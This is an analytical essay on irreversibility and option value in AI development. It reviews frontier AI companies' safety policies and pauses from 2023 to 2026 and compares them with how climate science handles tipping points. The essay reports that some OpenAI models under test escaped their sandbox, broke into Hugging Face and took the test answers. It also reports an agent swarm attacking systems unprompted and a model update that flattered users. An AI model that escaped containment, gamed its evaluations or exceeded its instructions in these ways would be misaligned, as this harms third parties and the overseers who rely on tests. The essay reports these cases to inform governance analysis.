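Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, independently reached a similar result, using the example of a ring road through the public forests around Paris. People seem to follow this logic. In *Experimental evidence on the irreversibility effect*, subjects who expected more information later took less irreversible positions at the start, as Henry's theory predicts. Henry's result is most secure for all-or-nothing choices like the road. Economists have found it much less general when the question is how much to build.

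Fisher is explicit about the condition. The option to postpone has value only because the decision-maker learns something by waiting.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose a company could finish a powerful AI system now. The company would gain 10 if the system is safe and lose 200 if it is not. If the company waits, it loses 2 but learns whether the system is safe, and it then finishes the system only if it is.

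| Chance that the system is unsafe | Build now | Wait, then decide | Never build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −11 | 7 | 0 |
| 2% | 5.8 | 7.8 | 0 |

At 10%, building now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200, or −11. A company that waits gains 10 nine times out of ten and pays 2 for the information, for an average of 7. The option value is 9 in the first row and 4 in the second, so it exceeds the cost of 2 in both cases. At 2%, building now would also be profitable on average, but waiting is still better.

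Now suppose that a rival may move first during the wait, which would cost the company 30. Waiting is better than building now as long as

chance of an unsafe system × 200 > 2 + 30 × chance that the rival moves first.

If the chance of an unsafe system is 10%, waiting is the better choice until the rival's chance of moving first reaches 60%. If it is 2%, waiting is better only up to about 7%. So if two companies both give the rival a 20% chance, one that puts the danger at 10% will wait and one that puts it at 2% will not. If the rival's system would be equally dangerous and a disaster would hit everyone, the limits fall to 36% and about 6%, because waiting no longer protects the company from the disaster.

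If waiting reveals nothing, its advantage disappears. At 10% the company should abandon the project, and waiting first would waste 2. At 2% it should build at once and gain 5.8, because waiting would reduce that to 3.8.

Real tests fall between these extremes. Suppose there is no rival, and that the tests pass every safe system but catch only some of the unsafe ones. If the chance of danger is 10%, waiting is better than giving up only if the tests catch more than 65% of unsafe systems. If it is 2%, waiting is better than going straight ahead only if they catch more than half. Amodei argues for slowing down on the assumption that a year or two of study would reveal a lot. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a dangerous system to behave well until it can win, so tests would catch almost none. If they are right, option value does not support a temporary delay, and the company has to decide whether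 to build based on what it knows today. For this reason, supporters of a ban base their argument on the size of the loss.

### The dilemma of control

Waiting has option value only if information arrives while the choice is still open. Collingridge, who wanted decisions about technology to be easy to correct, thought this rarely happens. He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and that by the time people see the need, change has become slow and expensive.

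Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the effect of lead in petrol. Today the effects are well known, but cities, jobs and habits depend on cars. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, adds that politics also makes a technology hard to change, because people who benefit from it band together and resist control.

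Collingridge proposed ways to keep technologies controllable, but Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that scholars cite his dilemma far more than they engage with these remedies. The remedies include developing several technologies side by side, so that nobody has to rely on one, and preferring many small units to a few large ones that need expensive, specialised infrastructure. The leading AI companies are moving in the other direction by training a few very large models in very large data centres.

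Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that nobody can know how much of it to buy without predicting how bad the mistakes will be. An engineer in 1908, for example, could not have priced a system for monitoring air pollution. If prediction is as hopeless as Collingridge claims, his advice is useless, and if some prediction is possible, he should have used it. The objection applies to AI too, since the company in the example could not decide whether to wait without estimating the danger. But Croy points out that ignorance comes in degrees, and that people in 1990 could forecast the effects of electric cars much better than people in 1908 could forecast the effects of cars. He advises making sure that some, but not necessarily all, of the options under development are easy to correct. This is reasonable when mistakes are tolerable, but if one of the other options could kill everyone,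 having a correctable one alongside it does not help.

### Sorting AI developments by how far people can undo them

Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in one direction. Planners therefore need to judge how irreversible a loss is. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* suggests asking how far an effect would fade if people stopped causing it, and how far they could reverse it if they tried. The answers give a rough order for five AI developments, from the easiest to undo to the hardest.

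| Development | What people can undo | Evidence | What is conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company runs a model on its own servers | Access, within days | Companies have withdrawn models and updates | Whether they would withdraw a very profitable one |
| People and firms depend on AI | Most of it, at a growing cost | Complaints have brought a withdrawn model back | That dependence ever becomes permanent |
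| Someone publishes a dangerous finding | Not the finding, but often the weakness it exposes | Moves to new encryption | How soon others would have found it |
| A developer releases a model's weights | Almost nothing | Copies have spread beyond recall | That a released model will cause a catastrophe |
| People lose control of an AI system | Perhaps nothing | Only minor incidents | That permanent loss can happen at all |

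A model that runs on the developer's own servers is the easiest to withdraw. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the new version flattered users too much. Governments can also step in. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and that the National Security Agency examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew. Withdrawing a model does not undo what it has already done, such as stealing data or writing malware that is now in circulation, and it does not stop anyone who has copied the model from using it.

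Dependence is harder to see because it doesn't begin on a particular date. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (2025) applies Collingridge's dilemma to AI and argues that using it in critical infrastructure can embed problems before anyone recognises them, but gives no measurements to support this. There are some small signs of dependence. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users complained so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Claude writes most of the new code at Anthropic, which could hardly withdraw it from its engineers without slowing down sharply. Neither case is irreversible, and engineers who wrote code by hand two years ago can presumably do so again. It is uncertain whether that will still be true in ten years, when many programmers may never have learned. The same paper attributes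 the dilemma to human decisions and institutions, which regulators can change. Keeping manual controls for power grids, a precaution that fits RAND's Rideout strategy, is a modest way to do so.

### The dispute over cryptography

Published findings are a more complicated case. In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly disclosed that researchers at each company, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. According to VandeHei, the companies had not broken any encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. He reports that officials asked them to pause this line of work, partly for fear that China might steal it, and that it is unclear whether all the companies did.

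*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues for caution in disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, but against slowing the research itself, because nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a handful of companies. Goldwasser is a Turing Award-winning cryptographer whose company sells encryption products.

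The evidence favours her on that point. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months of each other, so a third could presumably do the same, and secrecy can only gain time. That time lets defenders replace the vulnerable systems, after which publication does much less harm. It isn't needed to learn whether the findings are dangerous, as it was in the example of the AI system. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. Replacement gives only partial protection, since anyone who has already stored old encrypted messages could still read them once a method becomes available.

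The case for a pause is stronger than Goldwasser allows in one respect. Defenders already know that they must switch, so further details of the attack would help them less than they would help a thief, and a company can resume paused research but cannot take back a stolen method. But the same research might uncover a flaw in the new standards, which defenders would want to know about before moving everything to those standards. Anthropic had published AI-assisted results on that family of standards days earlier, including a new attack that Goldwasser judges would need astronomical resources to threaten today's systems. Publishing a result like that while withholding weaknesses in current systems seems a sensible way to separate findings people can safely discuss from findings that need time.

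### Released weights and lost control

A developer that releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot recall them. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted a copy online for anyone to download. A released model falls behind newer ones. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a model that matches the frontier today will have about a tenth of the frontier's time horizon in a year. But its abilities stay the same, so a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon in 2026 could still do so in 2036. Society could make the weapon less effective, for example with better vaccines, but there may be no single fix comparable to replacing an encryption standard.

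Permanent loss of control over an AI system remains conjecture. A swarm of OpenAI agents attacked other computer systems without being asked, but did little damage. Incidents like this show that AI systems sometimes exceed their instructions, but not that one could permanently prevent people from correcting it. If one could, the effects would not fade, and the system would resist attempts to reverse them. Planners therefore have to rely on argument and indirect evidence to decide how seriously to take this outcome.

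A model's place in the table also depends on security. If someone steals a copy of a hosted model, it moves from the first row to the fourth. VandeHei notes that the AI companies secure and police themselves, so a government that wants to treat hosted models as reversible has to know how well the companies protect them.

### A halt can have lasting costs

Holding AI back can also have irreversible effects. The OECD points out that the costs of a policy may be as irreversible as the harm it prevents, because some of the money goes into equipment with only one use. Climate economists face both problems, because greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time and money spent on cutting emissions is gone even if the danger turns out to be small.

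Delaying AI development may matter less for the money lost than for the benefits lost and the effect on the industry's structure. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that restricting the development of the most advanced AI would withhold benefits and could artificially concentrate the industry, giving the remaining firms opportunities to capture their regulators. A country that halts alone may never regain its lead, and experienced staff may leave for places where work continues. Xavier cites the International AI Safety Report 2026, which describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench weak measures and waiting for evidence may expose people to harm.

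A rule that is hard to repeal, such as the central ban in MIRI's draft treaty, may also outlast the reasons for it. In the earlier example, if a temporary halt becomes permanent, the company loses 2 and never gains the 10. At a 2% chance of danger, waiting is better than building now only if the chance of a permanent halt is below about 20%. At a 10% chance of danger, waiting is always better, because even a certain permanent halt loses only 2, while building now loses 11 on average. So the risk that a rule never ends matters much more to people who think the danger is small than to people who think it is large. This result depends on the loss of 200 being much larger than the benefit of 10. If the benefit were 100, building now would produce a gain on average even at a 10% chance of danger, and the risk of never building would matter a great deal.

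### How climate scientists handled tipping points

If any older field had solved the problem of permanent, abrupt and uncertain harm, it would probably be climate science. Since the mid-2000s some climate researchers have warned of tipping points, critical thresholds beyond which part of the climate system reorganises, often abruptly or irreversibly. Their position resembles that of people who would rule out some AI steps in advance. In 2007 Tim Lenton and Hans Joachim Schellnhuber argued that governments could discard any climate strategy that clearly fails to avert the risk of reaching such a point.

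Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, object that nobody knows the thresholds well enough to base policy on them. Their main example is the system of Atlantic currents that carries warm water north. One review estimated, with low confidence, that it would collapse at between 1.4 °C and 8.0 °C of warming. If every point in that range were equally likely, each extra tenth of a degree would add about 1.5 percentage points to the chance of collapse, and no particular temperature would stand out as the one to use as a trigger. There may not even be a single threshold, because in some climate models identical emissions sometimes cause a collapse and sometimes do not.

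Kopp and colleagues also separate properties that people combine under the phrase "tipping point". The loss of an ice sheet is irreversible but slow by human standards. Arctic summer sea ice, which researchers often list as a tipping point, seems to shrink in proportion to warming, and its loss does not seem irreversible. The distinction is useful for AI because people speak of a point of no return without saying whether they mean a sudden change, a permanent one or both. Dependence on AI might become permanent without any sudden change, and a sudden jump in a model's abilities may be reversible if its developer can still switch it off.

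Researchers who use the idea of tipping points can reply that an uncertain threshold is a reason for more caution. *The Global Tipping Points Report 2023* had more than 200 contributors. The review that gave the wide range for the Atlantic currents also concluded that warming may already have crossed five thresholds. Kopp and colleagues agree that cutting emissions is urgent, but they argue that thresholds do not help to organise the response. They fear that people will stop believing scientists if the world passes 1.5 °C and no sudden catastrophe follows. Governments negotiated that limit largely on grounds other than tipping points.

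They doubt that warnings of tipping points move people to act, but acknowledge that direct evidence is limited. In one experiment, people who read about tipping points were as confident that climate change could be controlled as people who read about gradual change. Governments tend to act after visible crises such as floods, and a tipping point is hard to recognise while it is happening.

Kopp and colleagues set a demanding test for governing by thresholds, in which each party must say what it would do if, and only if, it knew that a tipping point was about to be crossed. Coastal planning comes closest to meeting it. Planners in some places already allow for the high sea levels that would follow the collapse of an ice sheet, and they know how to respond, by building higher walls or moving people. They also have time, and a rise of several metres over many centuries is far easier to adapt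 to than the same rise over one or two. The Thames planners dealt with this milder problem, and their thresholds were mostly limits of structures that engineers had built and could inspect.

For most other proposed tipping points, planners have not identified any way to adapt in advance. Kopp and colleagues recommend describing such outcomes in detail without claiming to know their probability, and planning for them with methods designed for deep uncertainty. They also argue that every fraction of a degree matters because climate change already does harm that grows with warming. A government can therefore justify cutting emissions without knowing where any threshold lies. Similarly, reducing AI harms that already grow with capability, such as cyberattacks, would be worthwhile even if nobody ever agreed on the point of no return. But a government would still have to decide whether to take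 a step that might cross that point. Climate scientists have discussed the collapse of the Atlantic currents as a tipping point for about twenty years, and the only proposed responses are to cut emissions faster or to try emergency measures that nobody has tested on a large scale, such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth.

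## What happened to the AI companies' if-then safety policies, 2023–2026

Kopp and colleagues want anyone who governs by thresholds to say beforehand what they would do if a threshold were close. Climate negotiators have mostly not done this, but several AI companies have tried since 2023. In their frontier safety policies, tests of a model's abilities serve as signposts, capability levels as triggers, and stricter safeguards as the prepared action. The companies have also got further than most flood planners, because they have already had to decide how to respond to several of their own triggers, while London does not have to choose its next barrier until 2040.

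These policies are the best available test of adaptive planning for AI, though a badly controlled one. The companies adopted them voluntarily. California, New York and the EU have started to require the leading developers to publish a framework of this kind, but each company still chooses its own triggers. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and one designated officer decide whether the company's assessment of its own risks is adequate. The board can approve a new version at any time, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps to oversee the company. The lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that the policies work, because there may have been none to prevent. The record can show whether the companies noticed when their triggers were met, what they then did, and how far their rivals influenced them.

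### The design of 2023

Anthropic issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. As Anthropic (2026) describes it, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and model theft if a model reached certain abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. It grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 and ASL-3 had detailed requirements, but Anthropic left ASL-4 and above mostly blank because it could not yet say what models several generations away would need. According to GovAI's analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

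The policy also had a margin, like the gap between trigger and threshold in the dike example. Anthropic's testers were supposed to leave a sixfold buffer between the models they had cleared and the level of danger. They measured it in effective compute, which counts both computing power and improvements in algorithms. As an illustration of ordinary progress, a later version of the policy uses a threefold gain in each of these a year, or ninefold together. At that rate a sixfold buffer lasts

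12 × ln 6 ÷ ln 9 ≈ 10 months.

Anthropic tested every three months, so it would have had about seven months to prepare the next safeguards even if a model had entered the buffer the day after a test.

Anthropic also hoped that competitors would copy the policy and that a model reaching a threshold would provide evidence it could show governments. It expected governments to be helping by the time the hardest levels applied, because it doubted that it could protect a model from a hostile state by itself.

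As Anthropic had hoped, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and lawmakers later borrowed some of the principles. This is the clearest case in the record of rivals responding well to a plan, and it happened when copying the plan required little sacrifice.

### Nine versions in under three years

| Version | Date | Main changes to triggers and responses |
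|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Capability thresholds, required safeguards, and a pause if they are late |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Drops the sixfold buffer and fixed tests, doubles the testing interval to six months, adds a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Adds a weapons threshold, drops the promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excludes theft by sophisticated insiders from what ASL-3 security must prevent |
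| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the unilateral pause, adds public goals and regular risk reports |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | Reword the thresholds for AI research and new weapons, let the Trust request outside reviews |

Adaptive planners expect to revise their plans, so the reasons for the nine versions matter more than their number. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy and found some lapses (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests finished three days late. Some testers left out standard techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and the tests in one field were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. The company judged that these lapses created little danger, which seems right for the models of that year.

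Anthropic responded by relaxing the rules. It extended the testing interval from three months to six because the shorter deadline had made teams rush, and it dropped the sixfold figure for the buffer because, it said, the science of testing could not support a specific number. Both explanations are reasonable, but a planner who is unsure of the margin would normally start preparing earlier. Even with the sixfold buffer, a six-month interval would have left only about four months to prepare at the ordinary rate of progress. If progress were twice as fast, the buffer would last five months. Anthropic also tests whenever effective compute has grown fourfold, which would then take nearly four months, leaving about one month to prepare.

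Version 2.0 also weakened the required response to a model that could copy itself and survive without human help. Such a model would originally have required ASL-3 safeguards. After the change, it would prompt only more tests and faster preparation, because Anthropic no longer thought the ability dangerous enough at that level to need those safeguards. The Environment Agency also changed the dates in its plan for the Thames, but it doesn't benefit from weaker flood defences. When a company that profits from releasing models changes its own threshold, outsiders have difficulty telling whether it has learned something or finds the old threshold inconvenient.

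The design nevertheless worked at least once. In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards, which include classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical or biological weapons. It did so because it could no longer rule out that its models had passed the threshold, though it could not establish that they had. The company reports that the policy pushed it to build better classifiers at a reasonable cost. In the same month it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, arguing that the danger came from large numbers of users tricking a model and that theft by an employee would hardly affect this danger. The argument is plausible, but so is the suspicion that the company weakened the standard just before it had to meet it.

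Biology also showed why the later triggers would be harder to apply. Models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could not argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that it was high. A long laboratory trial that the company supported also had ambiguous results. Developers have more powerful models by the time such studies finish. At METR's latest doubling time, the best models' time horizon quadruples in about seven months, so a trial of that length can provide little evidence about the models that exist when it ends.

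### The end of the unilateral pause

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic reported that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the safety policy that set this threshold. In the previous version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), lists safeguards the company thinks the whole industry should adopt, but states that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

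Anthropic argued mainly that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Fortune (2026) quotes Kaplan as saying that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone". The company also said that ambiguous tests made a weak case for asking others to act, that American politics had turned towards competitiveness, and that one company could not achieve some of the highest safeguards alone. A RAND report on protecting models from the most capable states had described the necessary security as "currently not possible".

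Kaplan's claim follows the logic of the two-developer example, where a company that stops alone ends up worse off than if it had raced. But in that example, the developer that stops also removes its own share of the danger, which halves the total risk. The claim holds only if rivals would soon build the same system anyway, with weaker protections. That may well be true, but Anthropic withdrew its promise based on a forecast about competitors, and it conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

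Anthropic's best defence is that it dropped the promise openly. It could have kept the promise and defined ASL-4 so loosely that it would always comply, but it says it rejected that option as contrary to the policy's intention. A promise that nobody intends to keep is worse than none, because other people may rely on it. But Anthropic dropped the promise just as the trigger was becoming hard to rule out, which is when the promise would have started to constrain it. Residents on the Hutt River had a similar concern when they doubted that officials would honour a future trigger. Fortune concludes that the new policy leaves Anthropic significantly less constrained by its own rules than before.

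An appendix on competitors contains what remains of the commitment to delay.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety case | To match or exceed their overall protection, and to delay until it does |
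| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

A "highly capable" model is one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research. The second row resembles the conditional promises that can keep rivals cooperating, but its condition is hard to meet. If five competitors each have an independent 80% chance of showing strong safeguards, the chance that all five do is only 33%. The appendix has no commitment for a close race in which one competitor is careless, the case that worried Anthropic most. Version 3.1 later made explicit that the company may still pause whenever it sees fit. A discretionary pause can protect people as well as a promised one, but rivals and governments cannot count on it when they plan.

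Anthropic publishes more under its new policy. It releases a risk report every three to six months, and both the board and the Trust must approve any report that justifies going ahead mainly by citing the risks competitors already create. It also sets public goals, which it calls nonbinding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in February the company aimed to build an internal method of defeating its own biological-weapons classifiers that would find at least as much as all the outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic was moderately confident of doing this by January 2027 and declared the goal met in October. This is real progress, though Anthropic set the goal, chose the comparison and judged the result itself.

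The thresholds kept changing. In version 3.0, the threshold for new kinds of weapon was a model that could significantly help a moderately resourced team of experts cause far more damage than COVID-19 did. Since May, the damage need only be comparable to COVID-19's, but the model must be able to replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The lower damage requirement makes the threshold easier to reach, while the specialist requirement probably makes it harder.

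Anthropic reworded its trigger for AI research twice in under five months. In February the trigger was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In April the company specified that it meant progress in AI as a whole, since researchers who are twice as productive do not necessarily produce progress twice as fast. In July it added that faster research would not count if other factors slowed AI progress by as much. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", whereas a sea-level trigger such as +0.30 m has an agreed meaning, even if dike planners dispute when the sea will reach it.

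### OpenAI's pauses in August 2026

OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a level called Critical for the most dangerous abilities. A model reaches it in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can attack well-defended critical systems or plan and carry out a whole cyberattack. On 2 August 2026 OpenAI announced a new model, Astra, and five days later it paused some work on it. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber abilities. OpenAI had not rated Astra as Critical, although some accounts of the pause give that impression.

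OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, a statement from 18 August, gives two reasons for slowing down: preliminary evidence about Astra and the incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, had been taking an internal hacking test in an isolated environment. They found flaws that let them out, broke into Hugging Face's systems and took the test answers from its database, according to the technology outlet 智东西's *突发！OpenAI下一代模型Astra项目生变* (2026).

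The company halted reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to harden its research environments, test them with attacks and extend its monitoring. It also suspended many of Astra's training runs and evaluations. On 18 August these were still on hold, as was the largest reinforcement learning run the company had planned, while researchers ran smaller ones to see how the models behaved and whether the new safeguards worked.

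The delay to OpenAI's work is easier to estimate than the financial cost. The company lost two weeks of training on models close to release. *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that it also delayed Astra's wider release. By November OpenAI had a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the pauses set it back by at most about three months, and possibly much less. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources towards safety.

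This episode is the best evidence for adaptive planning in the record. OpenAI reached a trigger it had defined beforehand, treated an unclear result as a reason to stop, and used the pause to improve its safeguards. It also stopped internal work, where a pause mattered most because the models had done their damage during testing. But OpenAI learned only from the breakouts that it had several models its test environment could not contain.

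Altman said that the industry would eventually have to follow common safety standards and that OpenAI would act on its own until then. He expected the pace of AI development to depend increasingly on confidence in models' safety. In August, OpenAI was therefore pausing on its own, which Anthropic had declined to promise six months earlier. But OpenAI had not promised to wait for long, and a pause of a few weeks tests a company's resolve much less than an open-ended one.

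### From September's statements to a 14-day wait

In September the heads of several AI companies voiced support for slower development. Amodei's essay that month led to specific steps at Anthropic, which promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access, whether or not other companies did the same. Amodei reports that the evaluators have begun work. He adds that a White House accord on superintelligence recommended similar steps for the whole industry. The September essay did not say how far Anthropic would slow its own research.

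During the autumn Anthropic concluded that it had met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up AI research. Version 3.4 of its policy then calls for stronger security, closer monitoring of internal work and, if the public risk report leaves out important evidence, an outside review. It calls for a pause only if the appendix on competitors applies, which was probably not the case. Google DeepMind was crediting self-improvement for gains in its own Gemini models, so Anthropic was unlikely to have clear evidence that it was the only company to have reached this point.

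Anthropic slowed down anyway. On 30 November Amodei announced that pretraining of the next generation of models would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, lists the other measures. Anthropic will wait 14 days after finishing any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on improving later ones. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers against misuse improve, and some launches have slipped. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to safety and security, and more than 100 others were following, including several of the most senior capability leads.

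Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up half of it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence, and the announcement contained much else, but the rise does not suggest that the delay was ruinous for Anthropic.

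The delay, like the earlier date for London's upstream walls, came from planners who had decided to be more careful. No safety or security incident caused it, and no published rule required it. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Outsiders cannot check that judgement the way they could check a trigger.

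Häggström, who had compared Amodei's plan to driving slowly towards a canyon in fog, was scathing about the 14-day waits. He supposes that, once AI is improving itself, it takes six more generations of Claude before Anthropic can no longer stop it, and that all progress stops during each wait. The waits then delay that point by 84 days (6 × 14). He considers both assumptions generous, partly because it may take fewer than six generations.

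The second assumption certainly overstates the delay, because researchers keep working with the previous model while they wait. At the 1.5-fold speed-up assumed earlier, six waits add only 28 days, and Gould and Bostock's simulation gave 37 days. Even adding the full six weeks to Häggström's 84 days gives 126 days, about a third of the shorter period that Amodei says researchers need.

Nobody at Anthropic seems to have answered Häggström directly, but Amodei's essay, published two days earlier, contains the likely reply. He calls the wait "a first small step" and an experiment that the company may lengthen, and he wants the law to require 60 to 90 days of everyone. Anthropic is therefore prepared to wait alone for about a sixth to a quarter of the time it would accept if its rivals had to do the same. Few other figures in the record show so directly how much rivalry weakens a response.

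Häggström regards this condition as indefensible. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do. Amodei denies the premise because he believes developers can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but he names no finding that would change his mind. The wider argument is known as SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". The writer Scott Alexander has argued against it, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, have replied to him.

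Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's attempt to lead by example also speeds up the AI race, and he considers even its best safety measures badly inadequate. He is more even-handed about the company's record, writing that it sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes does not.

### How each episode fared

The flood planners' method depends on warnings coming in time, the system not working against the plan, and people being able to correct mistakes. The episodes met these conditions unevenly.

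| Episode | Did the signal come in time? | Did rivals change the response? | Could the company undo the step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025 | Yes, because Anthropic acted on doubt | Hardly | Yes, it could withdraw or restrict its models |
| Version 3.0, February 2026 | Unclear, since tests could barely rule out the next threshold | Yes, they were the main reason | On paper, though trust would return slowly |
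| OpenAI's pauses, August 2026 | Too late for Hugging Face, perhaps in time for Astra | Not visibly | Training yes, the break-in no |
| Anthropic's AI research threshold, autumn 2026 | Late, months after progress had sped up | Probably, because a pause depended on them | Unknown |
| The 14-day wait and the delay, November 2026 | No trigger set them off | Yes, they limited the length | Yes, until a new model helps to build the next |

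On speed, the companies did better than the trigger formula would suggest, but mainly when they treated an unclear test result as a warning, as Anthropic did with biological weapons and OpenAI did with Astra. If either had waited for proof, it would still have been waiting when the next model arrived. The threshold for AI research worked less well because Anthropic defined it as a rate of progress. Nobody can confirm that the rate has doubled until the faster progress has lasted for some time, so this kind of trigger goes off after the event it is meant to warn of. Lower, easier thresholds would have helped, and Anthropic has said in its policy since February that adding some might be sensible.

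Competition mattered most when the safety response required a large sacrifice. It led Anthropic to give up an open-ended pause and kept the company's voluntary wait to 14 days, but it did not stop Anthropic from building classifiers or OpenAI from suspending training for two weeks. The companies may also have used their rivals as an excuse. Outsiders cannot rule this out, because a company that wanted to race would give the same reasons as one that felt it had no choice.

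The policies have been tested least on permanent mistakes. The break-in at Hugging Face did little damage, and OpenAI could close the flaws its models had used. Companies have so far kept their strongest models on their own servers, where they can switch them off. Critics most fear a model that helps to build a successor nobody can control. That would happen inside a company, and the 14-day wait is the first measure in this record aimed specifically at it.

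In October 2026, Anthropic announced plans for a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). It also plans to restart pretraining that month. If the framework comes first and specifies what evidence would justify restarting, the company will have a trigger again. If pretraining restarts first, Anthropic will have chosen its pace before settling the rules for that decision.
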